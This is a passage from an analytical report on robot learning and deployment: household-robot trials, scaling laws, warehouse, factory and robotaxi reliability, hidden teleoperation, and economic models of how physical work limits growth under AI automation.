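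| Fold towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Some press accounts repeat Figure's own 9% for the total without Index, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. All of these numbers come from the company, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed.

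Scoring only whole chores makes the difference look larger than scoring each toy would. Suppose there are 14 toys and the robot has the same chance of success with each one. A robot that clears the room 5% of the time succeeds with about 81% of toys, since 0.81<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.05. One that clears it 40% of the time succeeds with about 94%. On this rough model, Index made the robot eight times as likely to finish but only cut its failure rate per toy to about a third. To clear the room 95% of the time, the robot would have to succeed with 99.6% of toys.

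The comparison networks also started with random weights, though few engineers would build a working robot that way. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network pretrained on images and text. So the experiment shows that pretraining on human video is far better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than pretraining on web data or robot recordings. Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy that was tested in the same place it had learned the task. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5 achieved the same success rate in unfamiliar homes with half the fine-tuning data. That is impressive, though the two models differed in more than their pretraining.

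The homes and objects in the test were new to Helix 2.5, but the chores were not. According to Infobae, no chore in the test made up more than 1.9% of Index, but in such a large collection that could still mean thousands of hours. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

### What robots gain from other robots' recordings

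In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether practice at many tasks helps a robot with one. The team trained networks on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, including the institute's own recordings of more than 500 tasks. It then fine-tuned these networks on single tasks and compared them with networks that had learned only the task being tested. The tests included 1,800 trials on real robots, in which the evaluators didn't know which network was controlling the robot.

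The broader training helped most when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned networks did significantly better on three under ordinary conditions and on ten under altered ones. On new tasks, they needed only a fraction of the demonstrations to match a network trained from scratch.

They did worse on one simulated task under each set of conditions. The robot never moved in nearly half the trials of turning a cup upside down. Without fine-tuning, the general networks did no better than the single-task ones in any of eight comparisons on real robots, and did worse in three. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the pretraining data, which may have contributed. It also chose tasks hard enough to keep success rates around 50%, so the study is better evidence about training methods than about how capable robots are.

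Physical Intelligence has tried to make its training data more varied by combining sources. It trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, along with data from other robots, laboratory recordings, spoken instructions from human supervisors and examples from the web. The company reports that π0.5 could do household tasks in homes that weren't in its training data. The training didn't prepare it for every kind of change, since it did much worse than Astra on the Galbot team's picking tasks.

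In a later experiment, Physical Intelligence trained models on different amounts of robot data and then fine-tuned each one on the same videos of people. Models trained on little robot data represented a human hand and a robot arm quite differently, even when the two were doing similar things. Physical Intelligence found that these representations became similar once the robot data was large and varied enough. The robots could then use what people did in the videos, for instance to clear away kinds of objects that the robot data did not include.

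Physical Intelligence's π0.7 receives more detailed instructions, including computer-generated pictures of how the scene should look after the next step. The company reports that the model can get one kind of robot to fold laundry using what it learned from other kinds. By contrast, the babies Adolph studied could not apply what they had learned about gaps while sitting once they began to crawl. A network that learns from many bodies at once may be less tied to any one of them.

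Physical Intelligence's experiment seems to conflict with Figure's, because Figure got a large benefit from human video without any earlier robot training. Figure had far more video, and its robot is built more like a person, so it may have needed less help translating human movements into its own. Testing both training methods on the same robot would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

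### Turning human video into robot data

A video shows what a person's hands did, but it doesn't contain commands for a robot's motors. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, describe one way to convert it. They started with about 104,000 hours of first-person video and discarded more than half, including clips where the hands were out of view or idle. They reduced each moment of the remaining 50,000 hours to 16 numbers, eight for each hand. Three give the position of the wrist in metres, four give its orientation, and one says how far open a robot's gripper would be:

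openness = (*d* − *d*<sub>closed</sub>) ÷ (*d*<sub>open</sub> − *d*<sub>closed</sub>)

Here *d* is the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger. If a hand counts as closed at 1 centimetre and open at 9, a distance of 5 gives an openness of 0.5. The same 16 numbers can describe a robot with two grippers, so one network can learn from both hands and grippers. They leave out the other three fingers and, like most such data, touch, which Brooks thinks dexterity requires.

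Training on even this reduced record raised robots' success rates. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a network on four tasks with a real robot, then tested it with a different tablecloth and lighting. Success rose from 2.5% of trials without human video to 67.5% when human video was included in the training. In another experiment, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success from 20.0% to 30.5% on 20 tasks with a real robot and no fine-tuning.

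Pretraining on robot data seems to help too. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, a network pretrained only on human video scored 92.1% after fine-tuning when the test scenes were as tidy as those in its demonstrations, but 68.9% when the scenes varied at random. A network pretrained on both human video and robot data scored 92.7% in the tidy scenes and 84.6% in the varied ones. But the second network also received a picture of the desired result, so the robot data may not explain all of the improvement. On the harder RoboDojo tasks, the network pretrained only on human video succeeded in 14.2% of trials, below both Astra and the best trained policy in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

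### Scaling laws for robots

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model improves as its developers add data, computing or size. For language models, such formulas gave companies the confidence to spend enormous sums on training. Ma and colleagues found one for robots by pretraining networks on between 100 and 50,000 hours of human video, fine-tuning them in the same way and testing them in unfamiliar simulated conditions. Success followed a log-linear law:

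success rate = *a* + *b* × log(hours of video)

Every doubling of the data therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 100 to 50,000 hours takes about nine doublings, so gaining as much again would take another nine, or about 25 million hours. A university could not collect that much, but people upload about 43,200 hours a day to Figure's app, so Figure could collect it in about 19 months, before discarding the bad footage. A day's uploads are 4.9 years of video, compared with the one year of teleoperation in Goldberg's data gap.

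The law can't hold indefinitely, since no robot can succeed more than 100% of the time, and nobody knows how soon improvement will level off. Ma and colleagues also saw steeper improvement when they added new tasks and places along with more hours than when they added only hours.

Figure found a similar law using a different measure. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest, and measured how far their predicted movements were from the real ones in recordings left out of training. This error fell steadily with each doubling of the data. Infobae reports that Figure used the smaller runs to forecast the error of the largest before training it, and that the forecast was off by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four models. Ma and colleagues mention that HumanScale and Dyna-2 also found such laws for predicted movements,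 Dyna-2 with a million hours of human video.

These laws make it more likely that further data will keep helping, but a robot that predicts movements more accurately may still fail to finish a chore. For example, it can follow the right path almost perfectly and still miss a towel because it closes its gripper a centimetre too high.

### Simulation and learned world models

Robots have learned acrobatics the same way they learned to walk, mostly by practising in simulation. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller that keeps the robot balanced while other software selects its actions. Figure trained the controller on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and in over 200,000 simulated environments running at once. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

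In this kind of training, the simulated robot tries to copy a person's motion and is rewarded for staying close to it and penalized for falling. Engineers vary the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the grip of the floor from one simulation to the next. A controller that copes with all of these variations has a good chance of working on a real robot, even though none of the simulations matched reality exactly.

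This works for a backflip because the physics is fairly simple. A robot's body consists mostly of rigid parts with known weights, and much of the time it touches only the floor. Six numbers describe where a rigid part is and how it is turned. But a towel can bend anywhere. A simulator that represents it as a grid of 100 by 100 points needs 30,000 numbers just for its shape, and must also calculate where the towel touches itself. Fabrics also vary in how they stretch and slide, and a tiny error can determine whether a finger picks up one layer or two. Cables are hard to simulate for similar reasons when they twist or snag.

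Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* calls explicit models of objects "brittle and unreliable" for towels, and the company's network turns images directly into movements without such a model. Real recordings avoid the problem because they show how towels actually move, so nobody has to write down the physics. In the Helix 2.5 test, the robot completed the two cloth chores more often than it tidied the toys.

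A learned world model is an attempt to combine accurate physics with practice that doesn't require a real robot. It is a network trained on a large amount of video to predict what the camera will show next, ideally for any movement the robot might make. A robot could try several movements in the model and choose the one with the best predicted result, or do much of its practice in the model. LeCun's proposal to predict an abstract summary of a scene is a similar approach.

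Ma and colleagues' networks predict both future video and the robot's movements. In one version, the network first predicts how the scene will change and then works out which movement would produce that change. It can therefore learn what a successful fold looks like in progress even from video with no record of robot commands.

A world model may predict a towel that looks convincing but moves in impossible ways, and a robot practising on it could learn a trick that works only in the model. World models trained on video will also be least reliable for tasks that depend on how hard the fingers press.

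### Own experience or other people's

Most of these robots learned manipulation from someone else's experience. Even in teleoperation, a person chooses every movement and the network is trained on the recording afterwards, which puts it in much the same position as the kitten in the gondola. The balance controller in Helix 02 differs because it learned partly from its own attempts, though in a simulated body.

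The learning claim explains rather poorly how robots have acquired household skills. Robots trained with recordings of other people finished 56% of chores in unfamiliar homes, compared with 8% without those recordings. Figure's *Project Go-Big* claims that human video, without any robot data, taught its robots to navigate cluttered rooms. A defender of the learning claim could reply that imitation can't take robots much beyond 56%, and that the rest will require practice. That may well be right, but none of these experiments compared an hour of practice with an hour of recordings, so they don't show which is more useful.

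If physical interaction builds general intelligence, training on robot data should make a model better at something besides controlling robots. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on robot data and another on an equal amount of ordinary video, then giving both the same problems in planning, causal reasoning and geometry, with no robot involved. The experiments in this section measured success at robot tasks or accuracy in predicting movements, so they can't show whether robot data improves a model's other abilities.

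Robot training could even make a model worse at other tasks. The TRI LBM Team lists "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier, among the unsolved problems of general robot models. One remedy is to keep web examples in the training data, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.5. If a model improved at geometry after such training, the web examples might be the cause, so researchers would need to compare it with a model trained only on those examples.

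## What robots do in commercial service

Robots in paid service are the best evidence of how much physical work machines can already take over, because a business that uses a robot every day soon finds out how often it fails and whether it saves more than it costs. Videos are weaker evidence because they rarely show how often the robot failed or how carefully engineers arranged the scene. In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025), the investor Stephanie Zhan warns that viral videos of humanoids don't show how a company trained its robot or whether the robot can work in an uncontrolled place.

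In *Where Autonomy Works* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks. They considered only robots that sense, decide and act without human control, and for each task they rated the kind of robot that did it best. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer (success with objects or places absent from training). The table shows how they rated each task.

| Level | What it means | Tasks |
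|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture, cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC, insert small objects precisely, water plants, clean a kitchen, take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled places | Sort packages, fold basic laundry, tidy a bedroom |
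| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in real use, within a limited area or role | Transport a person through a building, deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proven their economic value | Pick and place varied items, manoeuvre underwater |

### Why navigation and warehouse picking came first

Three of the four tasks at the top two levels are navigation. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but a hand that far off would miss the glass it is reaching for. Navigation also involves few of the contact forces that make manipulation hard to simulate. It therefore works even in harsh places. Hydrus, an underwater vehicle that costs $45,000, can film pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, and mining companies run thousands of driverless trucks at remote sites.

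Warehouse picking involves handling objects, but a company can design the warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It adjusts its grip to suit a book, a bottle or a bag of Skittles, and handles each item almost as fast as a person. When it can't handle an item, it calls for human help. But it works in a zone without people, and its hardware allows very little horizontal or vertical movement. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, seems to unload heavy boxes faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right container. Rivière and Denain interviewed roboticists and concluded that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

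Furniture assembly requires many different steps with parts of different shapes. In the closest demonstration Rivière and Denain found, a robot at Berkeley positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws. Cooking is also hard because a robot can't undo some mistakes, such as overcooking pasta. A chef with two Michelin stars uses a robot called Zippy, which grills meat at roughly 60% of human speed, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. The cooking task also requires a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted.

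### Towels, battery connectors and car parts

DYNA Robotics has the strongest record of sustained work with cloth. In one test, its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, or about one every 102 seconds. The company reports a success rate of 99.4%, which implies about five failures, and a speed of roughly 60% of a person's. At that ratio, a person would take about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate.

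In a commercial laundry, DYNA's system folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% of them passed the quality check. A laundry can tolerate the roughly 2,000 failures because refolding a towel costs very little. Rivière and Denain still rated laundry as "validated in lab" because their task includes shirts, trousers and sheets. If they had asked only about towels, DYNA's robots would have reached at least the pilot level.

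The rating for cables also depends on how one defines the task. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids from the company Spirit AI to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. This is impressive if true, because the connectors are on cables that twist and sag. But the robots repeat the same job in a place where they can reach the connectors easily. Rivière and Denain's task was to connect three types of cable inside a cramped PC case, which no robot had tried.

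BMW tested a humanoid, Figure 02, at its factory in South Carolina for ten months in 2025. Market Business News reports that the robot positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours and helped to produce more than 30,000 cars. That averages about one part every 50 seconds and three parts per car. The robot worked about 29 hours a week, less than a full-time worker. The pilot shows that a humanoid can repeat one useful movement for months, but these totals don't show how often a person had to step in.

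Evidence since February supports several of the ratings without clearly changing any. Helix 2.5's home trials are good evidence that robots can fold and tidy outside the laboratory, but the robots left almost half the chores unfinished. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, reports that a Galbot robot passed CATL's acceptance test for a production line in March, and that AgiBot robots work on lines for consumer electronics and car parts. These are further examples of robots doing a set job in a prepared place.

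Household work may be the first to move up a level. The Hindustan Times reports that Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour to clean customers' homes with a humanoid robot. If the robot does the work by itself, this is a pilot deployment. The price may not reflect the cost of the service, since Tau also wants the training data. Its competitor Asimov sends a human cleaner wearing sensors for $10 an hour, and the first visit is free.

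### Robotaxis

Driving is the clearest case of robots working at scale in a place that nobody designed for them. Alphabet's Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. According to Oh, it provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. It announced 500,000 a week in March 2026, and Sacra reports that it had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities by November. At 500,000 rides a week, that is about 18 rides a day for each vehicle. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the most recent cities to open were Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

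Waymo's growth rate since March is unclear. FutureSearch notes that the company was still reporting "over half a million trips each week" in mid-November, although its driverless miles had risen by about 50% since the second quarter, to 6 million a week. Waymo may be providing more rides than it has announced, or longer ones, or its cars may be driving farther between passengers. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from California's regulator to show that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, its busiest month in the state. Nearly half the miles it drove had no passenger, so total mileage is a poor measure of the cars' useful work.

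Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The cars had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025, so the claim draws on far more experience than any test of a household robot. But Waymo made the comparison itself, and it chooses where its cars drive, so a fair comparison needs human drivers on the same kinds of roads. The record is also less informative about deaths, because fatal crashes are much rarer than serious ones.

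Waymo's history could suggest how household robots will spread. The company was founded in 2009, according to Sacra, and took about 15 years to reach 50,000 rides a week, then less than two more to reach 500,000. Household robots may not need such a long preparation, because today's developers start with much better AI and a dropped plate does less harm than a crash. But a household robot has to do dozens of jobs rather than just one like a robotaxi.

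### Scripted robots and humanoids on stage

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. This count has little to do with autonomy, because the federation's standard definition of an industrial robot covers reprogrammable machines that handle things and move along at least three axes, whether or not they can see or make decisions.

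Most of these robots follow a script, such as welding the same joint on one car frame after another. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of new robots went to handling and machine tending, and 16% to welding and soldering. Astra and Helix have difficulty with similar manipulation, but a factory can make handling easy by delivering every part in the same position. So the 5 million robots show that machines can do a lot of physical work with very little intelligence if people first remove the variation from the task.

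Mobile robots are less common, but sales are growing quickly. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, 24% more than in 2024. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,000 of them, as one would expect if navigation is easier than manipulation.

Humanoids get most of the publicity, but few of them do ordinary work. The research firm Counterpoint counted about 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 and found that more than 60% were for entertainment, data collection or research. Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* gives the breakdown:

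| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Data production and research | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

Manufacturing and logistics together account for about 3,900 robots. Some of the robots that seem to be doing chores are collecting data. AgiBot, for instance, has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai, where people remotely control robots in an imitation convenience store.

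By contrast, another firm, Smart Analytics Global, estimated that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same six months, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counting everything except entertainment as commercial in Counterpoint's figures would still give only 66%, so different labels can't fully explain the gap unless Smart Analytics Global counts some entertainment as commercial.

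Other counts are closer to Counterpoint's. IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025. In The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics said that many of the humanoids sold that year were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were testing at most dozens in their plants. Most humanoids shipped so far have probably gone to shows, laboratories and data collection.

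### Reliability over many steps

Most of the deployed robots that handle things do jobs with very few steps. If a robot fails to pick up one item in a warehouse, it can call someone and move on to the next. Suppose instead that a job has 50 steps, that each one has to succeed, and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the chance of failure at another. If *p* is the chance of success at each step, the chance of finishing the job is *p*<sup>50</sup>:

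0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61

0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.95

On a job of 50 steps, all of which must succeed, a robot that is 99% reliable at each step leaves about four jobs in ten unfinished, and one that is 99.9% reliable leaves about one in twenty. A demonstration of a single step is unlikely to reveal the difference, because both robots will almost always succeed.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the robot can recover from its mistakes. Suppose it notices every failure and can try each step once more, with the same chance of success. At 99% reliability, it then fails a step only when it fails twice in a row, which happens once in 10,000 steps:

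(1 − 0.01<sup>2</sup>)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.995

Recovery has helped more here than making each step ten times as reliable. But the robot has to notice that something went wrong, which Astra didn't always do. If a robot notices only half its failures, it finishes about 78% of jobs. Some mistakes also can't be retried. If 10 of the 50 steps are like pouring milk or carrying a glass, where a failure ruins the job, the robot finishes about 90% of jobs even if it notices every failure in the other 40.

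A robot's failures aren't really independent of one another. It might do every step correctly in most kitchens and fail repeatedly in one with unfamiliar drawers. In the extreme case, it fails at every step in 1% of kitchens and never fails in the rest. It is then 99% reliable at each step on average, but it also finishes 99% of its jobs, however many steps each job has. Failures concentrated in a few kitchens are much easier for a company to manage than failures spread evenly, because it can avoid sending robots to those kitchens.

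Reliability also matters in simple jobs, because failures add up. A robot that moved as many parts as Figure 02 did at BMW, with 99% reliability, would fail about 900 times in 1,250 hours, or once every 83 minutes. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every 14 hours. At 99%, somebody has to stay nearby, which reduces the labour saved. The robot's body has to last as well. The company Reflex wants the wires in its humanoids to survive at least 20 million bends.

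### Hidden help

A robot that seems to work alone may have a person watching it through a camera. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home robot that will have only basic autonomy when it arrives. Owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder tasks. The Hindustan Times reports that some companies use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots.

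These robots can replace most of the labour even if they sometimes need remote help. If each robot needs help for 6 minutes in every hour, one operator could in theory look after ten, though fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. But such a system doesn't meet the physical definition of AGI, because a person handles the situations that require the most intelligence. Forecasters who count working robots therefore need to know how many hours of human attention each one uses.

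Companies may also change the workplace to accommodate the robots. For the Figure pilot, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved its 5G coverage. Such changes may well be worthwhile in a factory that will use the robots for years, but a household is unlikely to rebuild its kitchen. Fortune (2026) describes humanoids as expensive, fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings. It also reports that many of the 2025 orders in China came from state-owned enterprises, so the orders are weak evidence that the robots pay for themselves.

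Most of the figures on reliability come from companies that sell or use the robots. For underwater vehicles, Rivière and Denain found no published figures and inferred high reliability because customers had kept using them for years. The inference is reasonable because customers rarely keep paying for something that doesn't work, but it can't distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9%. Robotaxis are the main exception, since California's regulator collects data on rides and mileage. No comparable public record exists for household robots. A count of finished jobs and human interventions would be enough to show whether they are approaching the reliability that a 50-step chore requires.

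## How much work is physical, and what economic models conclude from it

The work claim, that AI without capable robots cannot do a large share of human work, depends first on how much work is physical. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that Americans could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs paid 46% of all wages, so on average they paid about 45% more than the other jobs. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper limit.

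A job can require someone's presence without requiring much use of their hands. A security guard has to be in the building but spends most of the shift watching. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) therefore looks at tasks instead of jobs. It uses three language models to classify 23,850 work activities from O\*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, and weights the results by the hours people spend on each activity.

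| What the task physically requires | Share of US labour time |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a computer | 48.9% |
| Sensing or moving around, without handling objects | 14.8% |
| Handling objects in a workspace that engineers can control | 16.2% |
| Handling objects in unpredictable surroundings | 19.5% |
| Sensing, moving and handling objects under time pressure | 0.6% |

About half of labour time involves the physical world, and 36.3% involves handling objects. (The paper's text gives 31.6% for handling, which doesn't match its table.) Robots with hands matter most for that 36.3%, because a phone camera or a cheap drone can often do work that only requires sensing.

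These figures are approximate. The language models worked from written descriptions of jobs, and when the researchers repeated the whole procedure on a sample, the runs agreed on physical requirements 89% of the time. The figure in the last row also looks too low. That row is meant for tasks that would fail if the worker paused for five seconds, yet the paper puts licensed truck driving in the row above.

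The job and task estimates differ mainly because Dingel and Neiman count only jobs that people can do entirely from home. Suppose a nurse spends two hours of an eight-hour shift on records. A count of jobs treats all eight hours as physical, while a count of tasks treats two of them as digital. If 37% of jobs were completely digital and everyone worked the same hours, the other workers would need to spend only about 19% of their time at a computer to reach the higher estimate:

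37% + (63% × 0.19) ≈ 49%

Counting jobs gives a better estimate of how many workers a chatbot could replace outright, while counting tasks better estimates how much time it could save. A chatbot that kept the nurse's records could not take over her job, but it would save her a quarter of her shift.

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, scored how closely robots' capabilities match the abilities each occupation requires. They found that 18% of US workers are in industries with high exposure to robotics, compared with 43% in industries with high exposure to AI. "High" means at least half a standard deviation above the average industry, so the 18% is not the share of work robots could do. The scores also don't account for cost or whether today's robots are good enough.

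Sartor and colleagues' comparison of occupations is a better test of the work claim. Across 22 groups of occupations, the ranking by exposure to robotics is almost the reverse of the ranking by exposure to AI. They also used earlier evaluations, in which experienced workers judged the output of language models released between 2023 and 2025. On average, these models could complete 52% of tasks in computing and mathematics to an acceptable standard without human edits, but only 12% in construction and mining. Construction scored lower largely because it had far fewer tasks where a language model could save time at all. Workers accepted between 50% and 69% of the answers in every group. A more intelligent chatbot would give better answers, but it still couldn't do physical tasks such as laying bricks.

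So the work claim is true of today's economy if "a large share" means a third or more. It is harder to say how much the economy could grow if AI did all the non-physical work.

### The bottleneck argument

Shares of jobs don't translate directly into shares of output. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warn that jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't are probably complementary, meaning that each makes the other more productive. An architect's drawings, for example, are worth little without builders. If AI made drawings free, the number of new houses would still depend on how many the builders could put up.

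Economists measure how easily one kind of work replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, here *s*. Let *C* be the amount of cognitive work and *P* the amount of physical work. If the two have equal weight, output is:

*Y* = (0.5*C*<sup>r</sup> + 0.5*P*<sup>r</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup>, where *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*

Equal weights are reasonable for a rough example, since both the wage and the labour-time estimates put about half of the total on each side. Start with *C* = *P* = 1, which makes output 1. Then let AI supply more and more cognitive work while physical work stays the same. If *s* = 0.5, then *r* = −1 and the formula becomes:

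*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*)

As *C* grows, 0.5/*C* shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so unlimited cognitive work would only double output. If *s* = 0.8, then *r* = −0.25, and output approaches 0.5<sup>−4</sup> = 16.

| Elasticity (*s*) | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | With 1,000 times | With unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
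| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No limit |

Modestly different estimates of *s* therefore lead to vastly different conclusions about what AI could eventually do without robots. The choice of *s* matters much less at first, since ten times as much cognitive work roughly doubles or triples output in all three cases.

In the same example, if each kind of work earns what it adds to output, physical work starts with half of all income. With *s* = 0.5 and ten times as much cognitive work, the share going to physical work rises to 91%, because it is now the scarcer input. Doubling the amount of physical work would also double the limit on output, so there would be a strong incentive to automate it.

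*s* probably differs between kinds of work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a model by Jones and Tonetti in which the slowest-improving tasks hold back the rest, so AI adds only about 4% to output by 2040. They object that this model uses one elasticity for the whole economy. They think any single value will be too high for work like construction, where AI can't easily replace people, and too low for purely digital work.

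### Restrepo's model and Bara's extension

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if computers can eventually do everything. In his model, the amount of each kind of work that gets done is:

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

Here *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power that the economy devotes to that work, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. If *α* is infinite, no amount of computing power can replace human labour in that work. Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that total computing power grows without limit.

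He assumes that computers will be able to control whatever machines physical work requires, and he includes energy as well as computing in *Q*. His AGI therefore meets the physical definition. The model describes what would follow once machines could do physical work, but it is not evidence that they will be able to.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an endless rise in its value. His examples include producing food and energy. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue without more of it. Suppose computers did half of the bottleneck work and people did the rest. As computing power grew, the computers' half would expand while the human half stayed fixed. An extra hour of the human half would become more and more valuable, until it was worth automating even if that took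 a huge amount of computing. So computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is:

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

*H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing. People still add to output but are no longer essential to it. A worker earns the value of the computing that her work saves. Labour's share of income is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the available computing power, and it falls towards zero as *Q* grows.

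Labour's share could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. On these figures, even if machines could already do every job, computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold before labour's share fell to half.

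Restrepo also describes how wages might change as automation spreads. If computing power is the main constraint, wages adjust gradually. If the constraint is that nobody knows how to automate certain tasks, the people who do those tasks may earn a large premium, which disappears suddenly when someone finds out how. Plumbers could therefore earn high wages for some years after AI had taken over office work, and then lose that premium quickly.

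Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes the physical ones take far more computing power to automate. He says he relaxes Restrepo's assumption that all tasks need the same computing power to automate, but Restrepo's *α* already varies from task to task. Bara adds the possibility that *α* is infinite for some essential physical task, or that computing power stops growing. In either case, people may have to keep doing that task, and labour's share of income stays above zero. If *s* = 1 and *α* is infinite, the share settles at the weight of physical work in the formula, which is half in Bara's example. If *s* were lower and the amount of physical work stayed fixed, labour's share would rise towards 100%, as in the two-input example.

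His numerical example assumes that replacing any work takes a finite amount of computation. An hour of cognitive work takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations to replace, and an hour of physical work takes 10<sup>21</sup>, or ten million times as many. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, computers can replace all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Labour's share falls from 100% to 50% and eventually to zero, so in this example physical work only postpones Restrepo's result.

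The delay between the two dates depends on just two numbers, the ratio of the costs and the continuous growth rate of computing power, which Bara sets at 0.2:

ln(10<sup>7</sup>) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 81 years

If computing power doubled every year, the delay would be only 23 years. Bara's growth rate looks low, because Restrepo's figures imply growth of about 29% a year between 1980 and 2007 and faster growth since.

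The cost ratio is even more doubtful. Bara assumes that controlling a robot takes far more computing than reasoning, partly because of detailed physics simulations. But Figure's Helix network runs on low-power chips inside the robot, while Astra needs a data centre. The main obstacles for robots seem to be missing data, a poor sense of touch and hands that wear out, and more computing may not remove any of these. An infinite *α* could represent such obstacles while they last, but they seem unlikely to be permanent, because human bodies show that a physical system can do the work.

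*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, models an economy in which AI improves with data, but each additional amount of data helps less. If different tasks are complementary, the economy still moves towards full automation, and investment shifts towards the tasks with the least data. If that applies to robotics, the shortage of robot data would attract investment instead of halting progress. The model describes the long-run outcome but doesn't estimate how many years it would take to get there.

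Even if robots did all the work, materials, space and energy could stay scarce and limit growth, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their comments on Restrepo's paper. Much of the income could then go to people who own mines and land, so a lasting physical bottleneck would not necessarily protect workers.

### Ways around the bottleneck

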